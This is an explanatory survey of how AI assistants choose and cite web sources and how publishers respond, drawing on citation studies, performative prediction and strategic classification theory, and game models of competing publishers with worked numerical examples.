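# How an AI assistant's choice of sources changes what people write and publish

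## How assistants choose sources and why writers respond

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions in prose, often using web pages that it retrieves while answering. Examples include ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. Most assistants add citations, which are visible links that credit particular pages. An assistant's source-selection policy is the set of rules by which it retrieves, uses and credits pages. Engineers write some of these rules, and the model learns others in training. The policy matters to publishers (anyone who puts content on the web, from a newspaper to a forum user or a headphone maker) because citations can bring them readers, reputation and sometimes money. Once publishers notice what assistants cite, they have reason to change what they write. The assistant then chooses sources from a web that its own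 policy has helped to change.

Search engines started a similar process long ago. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) point out that publishers tolerated and even encouraged the indexing of their pages because it sent them visitors. An assistant can satisfy the reader without a visit to the site, and Sadeddine and colleagues find no comparable exchange between AI companies and the sites they draw on, outside a limited number of licensing deals.

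### From question to citation

Suppose someone asks an assistant which headphones best block aircraft noise, and a small review site has measured forty pairs in a laboratory. The site's page can drop out at any stage between the question and the finished answer.

An assistant doesn't always search. OpenAI's current programming interface (API), through which developers send questions to a model, lets the model decide whether to search. A model that already associates certain brands with quiet cabins can answer from memory. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from search-enabled models in March and April 2025 and found no recorded page visit behind 15.6% of them. The figure was 34% for Google's Gemini models and 24% for OpenAI's GPT-4o models, all of which newer models have since replaced.

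When the assistant does search, it rarely uses the reader's words. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about the latest cancer drugs aimed at the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the results, for a particular compound. In Google's version, called query fan-out, the model generates a set of related queries and runs them at the same time. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser during an answer. The fast "Instant" setting of ChatGPT 5.5 ran an average of 1.45 queries per answer, while the slower "Thinking" setting of ChatGPT 5.4 ran 11.8 over about three rounds of searching. In 70% of the runs on Chinese questions, ChatGPT 5.5 searched only in English, which puts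 a Chinese headphone review at a disadvantage however good it is.

What the model already knows also affects its search queries. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, through the API, which returns the queries and retrieved pages along with the answer. The model wrote roughly four queries per question. It included a brand in its queries 67% of the time if it would have recommended that brand without searching, and 11% of the time otherwise. A page about a little-known manufacturer can therefore be left out because the queries don't name the manufacturer.

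Sites must meet certain conditions for assistants to retrieve their pages. OpenAI asks sites to allow its crawler, the program that fetches pages for the search index. For its AI features, Google requires that a page be in its index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, a short extract. The site must also be included in those features in Search Console, Google's control panel for site owners. Neither company guarantees that a page will appear if it meets these conditions.

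The system then merges the results of its queries and ranks them again. In the experiment by Chen and Koudas, the model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 44% of the pages ranked first in its own list, 12% of those at ranks six to ten and 3.5% of those at ranks eleven to twenty. Rank correlated more with how closely a page matched the queries in meaning (0.20) than with shared words (0.08), but both correlations were weak, so most of what determines rank remains unknown.

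A model may receive only part of a page, even one that ranks high. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its search tool returns a title, an address and a snippet for each result. OpenAI caps how much search text its models receive, and only its reasoning models can open a page. If the headphone site keeps its measurements in a table far down the page, the text the model receives may leave them out. Jiang and colleagues found that 17% of snippets from cited pages ran to at least 500 characters, compared with 2% of snippets from uncited pages. They treat this as an association, since snippet length may reflect the type of source or its position in the results.

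Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations, and the order of the sources can affect which ones it cites. Chen and Koudas gave models eight sources for each of 100 questions, in eight different orders. OpenAI's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last, whereas Google's model showed no such preference. Part of the advantage of a high rank in ChatGPT therefore comes from position rather than from the page itself. But a page had to be retrieved to be cited at all, since all 22,315 pages that OpenAI's model cited had appeared in its own search results.

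### Reading, using and crediting

An assistant reads a page when text from the page enters the model's working context. It uses the page when the answer would have been different without that text. It credits the page when the answer displays a link to it. A citation is good evidence only of the link, though publishers often treat it as proof that the assistant also read and used the page. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) likewise argues for treating exposure, citation and influence on the answer as separate outcomes.

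Assistants routinely read pages without crediting them. OpenAI's API gives developers a full list of the pages consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. In the 2025 answers that Strauss and colleagues studied, Perplexity's models recorded a median of ten pages visited and five cited, and Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. Display settings can also remove credit, as when developers use xAI's option to turn off the links inside an answer while the model still consults sources. These records don't show how many of the uncited pages contributed to an answer, because a page can enter the context and leave no trace in the text.

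An assistant can also cite a source it did not use, which is harder to detect and took an experiment to show. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) described post-rationalization, in which a model arrives at an answer and then looks for a document that seems to support it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a small open model. They gave it five passages and had it end every sentence with one citation. Then they copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still available. The citation moved in 9 to 15% of cases on three sets of questions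 based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. This shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but it does not prove that the original citations were false, and large commercial models may behave differently.

Assistants also name brands that none of their cited pages mention. In the answers Chen and Koudas collected, when ChatGPT named a brand that was not in the question, no cited page mentioned that brand in 46% of cases.

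Attempts to measure directly how much an answer uses a source rely on resemblance. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) score each cited page on how often and how early the answer refers to it, how many of the answer's paragraphs it appears in, and how much its wording overlaps with the answer's. ChatGPT cited 6.9 pages per prompt with an average score of 0.27, while Perplexity cited 16.4 with an average of 0.06. On this measure, each page ChatGPT cited contributed more to the answer on average. The score's weakness is that a headphone review that repeats what every other review says can closely resemble the answer, even if the answer would have been the same without it.

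### What publishers want and what they can do

The oldest reward for writers is visits to their sites, which bring advertising revenue, sales commissions and subscribers. A brand mention is valuable even without a link. For example, a headphone manufacturer gains when the assistant recommends its product, while the site that tested the product may gain nothing. Some publishers, such as health charities and campaign groups, mainly want their facts or framing to reach the reader. A few publishers are paid licence fees. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 million over five years for OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, and note that blogs and smaller newspapers can't get such contracts.

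A publisher that wants more of these rewards, or wants to stop giving its work away, has four options. The first is to rewrite existing pages, such as by adding statistics or a sentence that directly answers a likely question. These edits may help readers, or they may only make the page more likely to be selected, and much of the later theory depends on that difference. The second is to change its topic or format. Google, for example, advises site owners to publish first-hand reviews instead of summaries of common knowledge, which any model could produce.

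A publisher can respond by publishing more pages, and may be tempted to write one for each query that a model might generate when it rewrites a user's question. Google warns that creating pages for every variation, mainly to manipulate its rankings or AI answers, violates its spam policy.

A publisher can also withdraw access by blocking crawlers or moving its best material behind a paywall. For years, publishers largely couldn't leave Google's AI features without also leaving its ordinary search. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Google was testing a control that lets them do so. The control was rolling out by August, according to Southern's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (2026). Publishers can also use withdrawal to bargain. Britain's competition authority suggested that an earlier opt-out for UK publishers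 would put them in a stronger position to negotiate content deals, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026). In practice, blocking doesn't keep every page out of an assistant's answers. Chen and Koudas found that 7% of the pages ChatGPT cited were on sites whose published instructions barred its search crawler, though they read those instructions only after collecting the answers.

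Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing content so that assistants are more likely to retrieve, cite or name it. The term dates from a 2023 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, and *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) recounts its history. Search engine optimization (SEO) aims for a high position in the list of links returned for a person's query, so that the person clicks. GEO aims for a place in a written answer, based on queries that a model composed, and can benefit a publisher even if nobody clicks. Google plays down the distinction and says SEO remains the right approach to its AI features because they rely on its core ranking systems. But ChatGPT's citations clearly differ from Google's results. Jiang and colleagues collected five pages of Google results for each of their questions, and these included only 6% of the pages that ChatGPT 5.5 cited and 23% of the websites. A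 publisher can therefore infer a little from its success in Google about whether ChatGPT will cite its site, but almost nothing about which page it will cite.

### The feedback loop

With these pieces in place, the loop runs as follows for the headphone site.

1. The assistant answers questions about headphones from the pages that its policy selects. The site's laboratory measurements are among them, and some answers credit the site.
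2. Many readers stop at the answer. The site loses visits and commissions, while a manufacturer that the answers recommend gains customers.
3. Both publishers study their traffic and their mentions, and form a view of what the assistant rewards.
4. The manufacturer adds dozens of pages on aircraft noise. The review site moves its measurements behind a paywall.
5. The next search draws on more marketing copy and fewer measurements. If the answers get worse, the assistant's operator may adjust the policy, and publishers then respond to the new one.

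RTINGS.com, which buys and tests products in 28 categories, announced in *Revamping Our Membership Program* (2026) that only members would now see its full test results. It said this was because fewer people click through from Google and AI systems reuse its results, often without attribution. This is the publisher's own account of its motives, and RTINGS had run a softer paywall for some years, but it links a specific restriction to specific losses. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that also tests products, saw visits fall by double digits over 18 months, at times by close to 30%, according to What's New in Publishing's *Consumer Reports’ Membership Model Shields Revenue as Traffic Declines*. Members already provided most of its income, so the decline put less pressure on it to change.

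The loop could end well if assistants reliably credited original measurements and readers followed the links, because more sites would then have reason to buy a microphone and test headphones. Sadeddine and colleagues describe the opposite outcome, in which lost traffic removes the incentive to write and assistants run short of material, but they offer it as an extrapolation. Performative prediction, the theory of predictions that change what they predict, formalizes the question of whether an assistant's policy and publishers' responses ever stabilize together.

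### What would count as evidence

To show that a feature of a page earns citations, a researcher has to change only that feature. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their own data, saying that it would take randomized rewrites and repeated queries to the live platform to show that adding a comparison section will raise a page's future use. The queries need repeating because answers vary so much. Jiang and colleagues found that 44.5% of the pages ChatGPT 5.5 retrieved for a question appeared in only one of 20 runs.

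To show that citations bring visits, or that answers take them away, researchers need to compare similar pages or regions with and without AI answers. The best evidence of how publishers respond would be dated changes in what they write, compared with the output of publishers the assistants had not affected. The effect of a changed web on the assistants' answers is the hardest to establish. Researchers would need archived copies of both the web and the policy, so that they could run the old policy on the new pages and see how the writers' changes alone had affected the answers.

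No single method covers all of this. Researchers can use mathematical models to trace the whole loop over many rounds, but they have to assume what publishers want and know. In ranking contests, real writers or AI agents revise documents over several rounds to rank higher, so researchers can observe how they adapt. However, the organisers set the topics and prizes, and contestants don't have to fund a newsroom. In natural experiments, researchers use events such as the staggered launch of a product to compare groups of real publishers. They can measure visits and output, but they usually can't see the selection policy, and the comparison can't show the effect of a change that reaches every publisher at once.

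Citation logs record which sources assistants select on a much larger scale than the other methods can, but they don't establish why. Chen and Koudas compared how ChatGPT's citations varied among pages of the same website across two-week periods. Periods two weeks apart shared 40% of that variation, and periods ten weeks apart shared 14%. They attribute the drift to the model rewriting its searches for every answer and to search results changing over weeks. But they downloaded each page only once, so they cannot distinguish changes in the engine from changes publishers made to their pages.

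## Performative prediction and strategic classification applied to citation

A prediction is performative when people's use of it changes the thing it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation app after a concert. The app predicts which road home will be fastest, many drivers take it, and the road jams.

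A source-selection policy can fail in the same way. Suppose engineers notice that pages with many statistics tend to be good, so they make their assistant cite such pages more often. Writers see this and add statistics, even writers who have measured nothing. The number of statistics on a page then becomes a worse predictor of its quality.

The usual remedy is to refit the policy to fresh pages each time writers respond. Researchers have worked out under what conditions this process converges, and have shown that it can converge on a policy that isn't the best one available to the assistant.

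### Stable and optimal policies

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes the feedback with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the settings of an assistant's policy, such as the weight it puts on statistics, and D(θ) is the mix of pages, with their features and true quality, after writers have responded to those settings. The mix therefore depends on the policy, whereas ordinary machine learning treats it as fixed.

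A loss function ℓ(z; θ) puts a number on how badly policy θ misjudges page z. The performative risk of a policy is its average loss on the pages it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The policy appears twice in this formula because changing the policy affects both how the assistant judges pages and which pages exist.

A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would do better on the pages it has brought about, so an operator who refits it to the current web gets the same policy back. A policy is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each candidate is judged on the pages it would itself bring about. Operators can check stability using only the web they have, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to confirm a policy is optimal, they would need to know how the world would respond to every alternative.

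Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal settings can differ. A visible feature X is either +1 or −1. The forecaster puts the chance of heads at 1/2 + θX, and the true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so a bold forecast partly fulfils itself. The stable setting is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the stable setting is 0.222 and the optimal one is 0.25. The forecaster does best by being bolder than the data warrant, because a bolder forecast makes the coin more predictable. When writers game a cue, the optimal setting can instead be lower than the stable one, so that the assistant does best by relying on the cue less than the data suggest.

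### A worked example of refitting

Frankel and Kartik (2019) model this kind of gaming in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, with search engines as one application. Adding random noise to their model gives an example small enough to solve by hand.

Each page has a quality q, which varies across pages with variance 1. The assistant can't see q, so it gives a weight w to a cue it can see, such as the number of statistics on the page, and scores the page at w times the cue. The cue is the sum of the quality q, random noise with variance 1, and w times g, where g is the writer's gaming ability. g is independent of quality and has variance s². A writer with a high g adds many statistics for every unit of weight. All quantities are departures from their averages, because the assistant could subtract any increase in the cue that was the same for every page. Gaming therefore makes the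 cue a worse guide to quality only when some writers do it more than others.

When engineers refit, they choose the weight that best predicts quality from the cue on current pages. That weight is the covariance of the cue with quality, which is 1, divided by the variance of the cue, which is 2 + s²w². A refit therefore replaces the old weight w with 1/(2 + s²w²). Once writers have responded to a weight, the average squared error of the scores is

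(1 − w)² + w² + s²w⁴

The first term is the part of quality that the score misses, the second is noise, and the third is gaming. The gaming term grows with the fourth power of the weight because a higher weight causes more gaming and also multiplies its effect on the score.

When s² = 4, the best weight before writers game the cue is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.5. Once writers respond to that weight, the error rises to 0.75. The first refit cuts the weight to 0.333. Writers then game the cue less, so the next refit raises the weight to 0.409, and the one after lowers it to 0.375. The swings shrink until the weight settles at about 0.385.

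| Policy | Weight | Error after writers respond | Weight the next refit would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the cue | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Fit before any gaming | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.333 |
| Stable | 0.385 | 0.615 | 0.385 |
| Optimal | 0.341 | 0.605 | 0.406 |

Frankel and Kartik prove in general for their model that the optimal weight is lower than the stable one. At the stable weight, the score already fits the current pages as well as it can, so a slight cut in the weight worsens the fit only very slightly. The same cut immediately reduces gaming, which makes the cue more informative. For small cuts, the gain in information outweighs the loss of fit.

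To stay at the optimal weight of 0.341, engineers have to avoid refitting it to the pages that exist at that weight. On those pages, a weight of 0.406 would lower the error to 0.594. But if the engineers adopt it, writers respond and the error rises to 0.626. Frankel and Kartik therefore describe the optimal policy as requiring commitment.

In this example, commitment lowers the error only from 0.615 to 0.605. It can help much more when the most skilled gamers produce the worst pages. Frankel and Kartik show that if this negative correlation between quality and gaming ability is strong enough, and the other parameters are suitable, the stable policy can be almost as bad as ignoring the cue while the optimal policy is almost perfect.

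Refitting can also fail to settle. If the weight is slightly off its stable value, the next refit overshoots that value by 2s²w³ times the original gap. With s² = 4 this factor is 0.46, so the gap shrinks by more than half each time. The factor reaches 1 when s² = 32, where the stable weight is 0.25, and for larger s² the gap grows with each refit.

At s² = 100, the weight eventually alternates between about 0.456 and 0.044. At the higher weight, gaming distorts the scores so much that the error is 4.8, nearly five times what it would be if the assistant ignored the cue. At the lower weight, the error is 0.92 because the assistant barely uses the cue. A stable weight still exists at 0.185, with an error of 0.815, but engineers who refit only to the latest pages will move away from it unless they start exactly there.

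### When refitting converges

Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for refitting to converge, which depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε is the most that the mix of pages can shift per unit of change in the policy. They measure this shift by the earth mover's distance, the average distance pages must move to turn one mix into the other. The strong convexity γ measures how steeply the loss curves upward as the policy moves away from its best setting. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the policy or the data change slightly.

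Their theorem is that repeated refitting converges to a single stable policy from any starting point if ε is less than γ/β. A policy change of size 1 moves the pages by at most ε, which in turn changes the best-fitting policy by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each refit at least halves the distance to the stable policy. A second theorem adds the condition that a small change in a page can change the loss on it only by a proportionally small amount. The distance between any stable policy and any optimal one is then at most proportional to ε. Under these conditions, an assistant whose writers barely react loses little by relying on refitting alone.

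Refitting can fail to converge if any one of the convergence theorem's conditions is missing. The theorem doesn't cover the worked example above, because squared error isn't strongly convex on every page (a page with a cue of zero gets the same score whatever the weight). The limit of 32 therefore has to be derived from the refitting formula itself.

Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable policy, which can be adapted to citation. Suppose an assistant sets its trust in the statistics on some topic at a number between 0 and 1. If trust is one half or more, writers find it worthwhile to invent every statistic, so the right level of trust is 0. If trust is below one half, they invent none, and the right level is 1. An assistant that keeps resetting its trust to fit the latest statistics will alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The error is smallest when trust is set at one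 half, but even then it is one half.

Engineers can influence these dynamics by choosing when to release a new policy. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) distinguish updating a model from deploying it, since people respond only to the deployed version. They studied gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps, and found that γ/β is a sharp threshold for it too. In their experiments within the threshold, deploying after every update worked better when the response was weak, while collecting more data between deployments worked better when it was stronger. This is a reason to change an assistant's policy less often if writers react strongly to it.

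### Stability for any kind of response

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a result about online algorithms, which keep updating a policy as data arrive. The result needs no assumption about how people respond, so it holds even when the response jumps, as in the example about trust. An online algorithm has low regret if, over many rounds, its average loss is barely higher than that of the best single policy chosen afterwards for the same data. Gradient descent has low regret for a broad class of losses, and so does refitting to the entire history of data if the loss is strongly convex.

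Farina and Perdomo show that any low-regret algorithm reaches a looser form of stability than the one discussed earlier. Suppose an assistant has used a thousand policies in turn and now picks one of them at random each time. No single policy would do noticeably better than this mixture on the pages people publish in response to it. Any advantage is at most the algorithm's average regret per round, which approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The last policy the algorithm produced needn't be stable by itself. Farina and Perdomo note that a single stable policy may not exist and that, when responses are strong, finding one can be computationally intractable.

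In the trust example, an assistant that refits to all past pages, instead of only the latest ones, settles close to one half. In the worked example with s² = 100, the same change stops the weight from alternating and brings it to about 0.185. Using old data therefore dampens the feedback, but it leaves the assistant at the stable weight instead of the optimal 0.152.

This kind of stability is judged in hindsight, by comparing policies on the pages that actually appeared, although a different policy would have led writers to produce different pages. In *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) contrast ordinary regret with Stackelberg regret, which compares the algorithm with the best fixed rule when people respond to that rule. They show that, in the worst cases, every algorithm whose ordinary regret per round vanishes has a Stackelberg regret that grows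 in proportion to time, and the reverse also holds. An assistant can therefore look faultless on its own records even when a different policy would have served readers much better.

### Paying to be selected

Strategic classification explains why people respond as they do, which the theory so far does not. In this account, people change their features whenever the reward is worth more to them than the effort or expense of the change. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use school admissions as their motivating example. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might use it. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

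"Strategic Classification" treats the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting the Contestant. The Contestant sees the rule and changes its features if acceptance is worth more to it than the lowest-cost change that secures it. The Jury's score depends on whether it accepts those who deserved acceptance on their original features. Perdomo and colleagues show that this game is a special case of performative prediction, in which the Jury's best rule is the performatively optimal one.

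If the Jury knows how much effort gaming takes, it can allow for it. Suppose an assistant rates pages from 0 to 100, pages that honestly rate 60 or more deserve a citation, and a citation is worth just enough to any writer to justify the effort of gaining 10 extra points. If the assistant cites every page that reaches 60, pages that deserve 50 will get cited. If it raises the bar to 70, only deserving pages can reach it. But a writer whose page honestly rates 65 then has to game the rating to get the citation the page already deserved. The higher bar works perfectly only if gaming takes every writer the same effort, and in the worked example it doesn't.

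Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for cases where the burden of gaming a rule has a simple structure, such as the price of the extra books. Without such a restriction, they proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers could easily change some features, but removing a harmful link defeated the purpose of the message. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the burden was wrong. Cues that writers can't fake without giving up what they wanted from the page are similarly useful to an assistant.

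An operator may not be able to keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Inferring a rule is easier when every answer displays its citations. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reports work by Ghalme and colleagues in which hiding a rule sometimes lowered its errors and sometimes raised them. Publishing a rule can help because the operator can then predict how people will respond.

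### Gaming and improvement

Writers who want more citations can game the score or improve their pages. Gaming raises a page's score without making the page more useful, while improvement raises both its score and its usefulness. A headphone reviewer, for example, might improve a page by buying a microphone and testing more headphones. Hardt and colleagues treat every response as gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can lead people to choose improvement.

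"How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?" models a person who divides a limited amount of effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more features, and the evaluator sees only those features. The main example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. The same example, with the same numbers, applies to a headphone site.

Suppose an assistant scores pages on how detailed they are and how many other sites refer to them. An hour of real testing adds 2 points to each score. An hour of padding adds 3 points to detail only, and an hour spent arranging links adds 3 points to references only. If the assistant rewards only detail, an hour of padding earns 3 points and an hour of testing earns 2. If it weights both scores equally, an hour of testing earns 4 points and an hour of either trick earns 3. Testing raises each score more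 slowly than the matching trick does, but it earns more in total because it raises both.

Now suppose that better writing tools and a busier market in links raise the yield of each trick to 5 points an hour. A writer can then replace an hour of testing with 24 minutes of padding and 24 minutes of arranging links, and produce the same cues 12 minutes sooner. No rule that rewards higher values of these two cues can make testing worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. Unless a quicker substitute exists, a weighted sum of the cues can induce the effort that the evaluator wants. When there is one, as here, adjusting the weights can't help, and the assistant needs different cues, such as facts that it can check.

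The result assumes that the evaluator knows how each activity affects the features, which for citation is a causal question. Pages with statistics may be better because statistics help readers, or because careful writers happen to include them. Rewarding statistics produces better pages only in the first case. Podimata describes a finding by Miller and colleagues that designing rules that encourage improvement and discourage gaming amounts to working out the causal structure behind the features.

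The advice to rely less on cues that people can influence also changes if people respond by making real improvements. Frankel and Kartik assume that people respond only by gaming the cue, but note that a designer who also values the extra effort should put more weight on the cue than accuracy alone would justify, possibly more than the stable weight. An assistant that stopped rewarding detailed measurements because some writers fake them would also remove a reason to make real ones.

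### How far an assistant can move writers

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how strongly a firm can influence the people who use its platform. Performative power is the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by choosing a different policy. One of their examples is a video platform such as YouTube, where creators adjust the length, type or description of their videos to suit the ranking. For an assistant, the data would be the features of publishers' pages.

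In their model, people spend no more on adapting than they would gain by being selected rather than taking their best alternative. Other things being equal, an assistant with more users can therefore get writers to change their work more, because its citations bring more readers or customers. A publisher with other good sources of income, such as Consumer Reports with its paying members, will change less.

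Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which a firm fits its policy to existing data, from steering, in which it chooses a policy partly for its effect on future data. They prove that the gain from steering is at most proportional to the firm's performative power. A small assistant therefore gains little by anticipating how writers will respond to its choice of sources, while a dominant one could gain much more.

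But the policy is optimal only by the firm's own measure. The same authors suggest that a platform could steer creators toward consistent videos because their popularity is easier to predict. An assistant could similarly steer publishers toward uniform pages that are easy to summarize, even if readers would learn more from other pages.

Competition weakens each firm's ability to steer the population. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner show that when many firms share the same population and each has little power, the market approaches the stable policy that repeated refitting is meant to reach, rather than the optimal one. In the worked example with s² = 4, suppose several assistants of equal size each choose their best weight, and writers respond to the average. A single assistant chooses 0.341, two settle at 0.360, ten at 0.380, and a very large number at the stable weight of 0.385. The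 weight rises because an assistant that relies less on a useful cue bears the whole loss in accuracy, while its rivals share the benefit of reduced gaming.

Researchers can estimate a firm's performative power without knowing its algorithm or aims. Performative power is the largest change that any of the firm's policies could cause, so the measured effect of any single policy change gives a lower bound.

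### Where citation departs from the theory

Nobody knows the distribution map for citation. An operator sees only the web that exists under its current policy, which every other assistant and search engine also affects. An ordinary A/B test, in which a random group of users gets a new policy, wouldn't show how writers respond to it, because every writer would face the same blend of the two policies. The operator would have to vary the policy by topic or by site and then wait for publishers to react.

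Writers also have to guess how an assistant chooses its sources. *Strategic Classification* assumes that people know the rule and respond optimally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who don't fully understand the rule or how their own features affect one another. Podimata reports that there is no standard model of such partial knowledge yet, and that standard methods can be brittle when people don't respond as the theory predicts. Publishers have especially little information about the rule when an assistant writes new search queries for every answer.

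The worked example also assumes that engineers learn each page's true quality when they refit. In practice they use stand-ins for quality, such as ratings from users or paid graders. If writers can influence those too, refitting may reward the gaming it was meant to correct.

Publishers' choices often change abruptly, because an assistant either cites a page or doesn't, and a site either puts up a paywall or stays open. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can choose between improvement, which takes more effort but is sure to work, and manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail. Those close to the acceptance threshold choose manipulation, whatever the relative effort. A small change in a citation threshold could therefore switch some writers from doing nothing to gaming. If publishers differ enough, their individual changes may average out into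 a smooth response across the web. If many of them sit near the same threshold or copy one another, the web as a whole can change abruptly, and the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues no longer applies. Farina and Perdomo's result still applies, but it guarantees only a stable mixture of policies, and it assumes that the data respond to whichever policy the assistant has just drawn. A publisher who updates a page twice a year can respond only to the average.

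In the basic theory, Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same policy twice produces the same data both times. But a review site that has closed its laboratory won't reopen it as soon as an assistant returns to its old rule for choosing sources. Farina and Perdomo extend their stability result to data that depend on the whole history of policies, though this doesn't recover the measurements lost when the laboratory closed.

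Competition between publishers is the hardest feature to include in the model. In the worked example, each page gets its own score and no writer's gain affects another's. But an answer has room for only a few citations, so whether adding statistics is worthwhile depends on how many competitors have already added them. The same policy might then lead to a web where everyone pads their pages or one where hardly anyone does, depending on what each publisher expects the others to do. A map that assigns a single mix of pages to each policy can't represent both outcomes, which is why other researchers model publishers as players in a game.

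## Game models of publishers competing for citations

Game theory can represent publishers who compete for the same few citations. Each publisher is a player, the page it writes is its move, and the assistant's policy determines how much credit each player gets. The main question is whether publishers reach an equilibrium, where no publisher would gain by being the only one to change its content. Without an equilibrium, publishers may keep rewriting pages only to stay ahead of one another.

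Researchers at the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel, developed most of these models. They started with search engines that rank pages, and in 2026 they extended the models to assistants that write answers.

### The publishers' game

*The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) presents the basic model. It treats each document as a point in a space, similar to how language models turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The reader's question is a point in the same space, called the target, and documents closer to the target are more relevant.

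Each publisher also has an initial document, which it would write if nobody ranked its work. Moving away from that document has a cost. A headphone laboratory might prefer to publish full measurement tables, for example, and have to cut them to match a question about which pair to buy for a flight. Finally, a rule divides one unit of exposure among the publishers. The payoff to publisher i is

uᵢ = rᵢ − λ d(xᵢ, xᵢ⁰)

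Here rᵢ is the publisher's share of the exposure, xᵢ is the page it writes and xᵢ⁰ is its initial document. The term d is the squared distance between xᵢ and xᵢ⁰, scaled to be at most 1, and λ sets how much the publisher's payoff falls as that distance grows.

Publishers revise their pages through better-response dynamics, in which one publisher at a time switches to a page that gives it a higher payoff, given what the others have written. The new page needn't be the best available, and the publishers can move in any order. A rule for choosing sources that brings every such sequence to an end would therefore also lead real publishers to stop revising, as long as they edit only to raise their payoff and ignore very small gains.

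### Two publishers and one target

Suppose two headphone sites, A and B, compete over one question. Both prefer to write at 0, the target is at 1, and moving to x lowers a site's payoff by 0.6x². If both stay at 0, they split the credit and earn 0.5 each.

A winner-takes-all rule gives all the credit to the page closest to the target, or splits it in a tie. Suppose the sites move in multiples of 0.1 and always make the most profitable change. A moves to 0.1 and earns 0.994, the full credit minus a cost of 0.006. B now earns nothing, so it moves to 0.2 and earns 0.976. They keep overtaking each other until B reaches the target and earns 0.4.

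That leaves A at 0.9, with a cost of 0.486 and no credit. If A matched B, it would get half the credit at a cost of 0.6, so it returns to 0 instead. B can now win without being at the target, so it moves back to 0.1, and the race starts again with the roles reversed.

Smaller steps wouldn't create an equilibrium. When one site is ahead, it gains by moving back toward its rival, as long as it keeps the lead. When the sites are tied short of the target, either gains by moving slightly forward. When they are tied at the target, each loses 0.1 and would do better at position 0. These cases cover every pair of pages, so the game has no equilibrium. Madmon and colleagues prove the same for any cost factor above one half. With a factor of 0.4, both sites could stay at the target and earn 0.1 each.

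A linear rule starts from equal shares and adjusts them in proportion to how much closer a page is to the target than its rivals' pages are on average. With two sites and a slope of one half, a site at x whose rival is at y gets a share of

1/2 + 1/2 [(1 − y)² − (1 − x)²]

As a site moves forward from x, its share grows at a rate of 1 − x and its cost at a rate of 1.2x. These rates are equal at x = 1/2.2, or about 0.455. The rival's position affects how much credit the site gets but not which page is best for it, so both sites settle at 0.455.

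Each site then still gets half of the credit, as it did at 0, but its payoff is 0.124 lower. Both would be better off if neither had moved. But a site that stayed at 0 while its rival moved to 0.455 would have a payoff of only 0.149, compared with 0.376 if it moved too.

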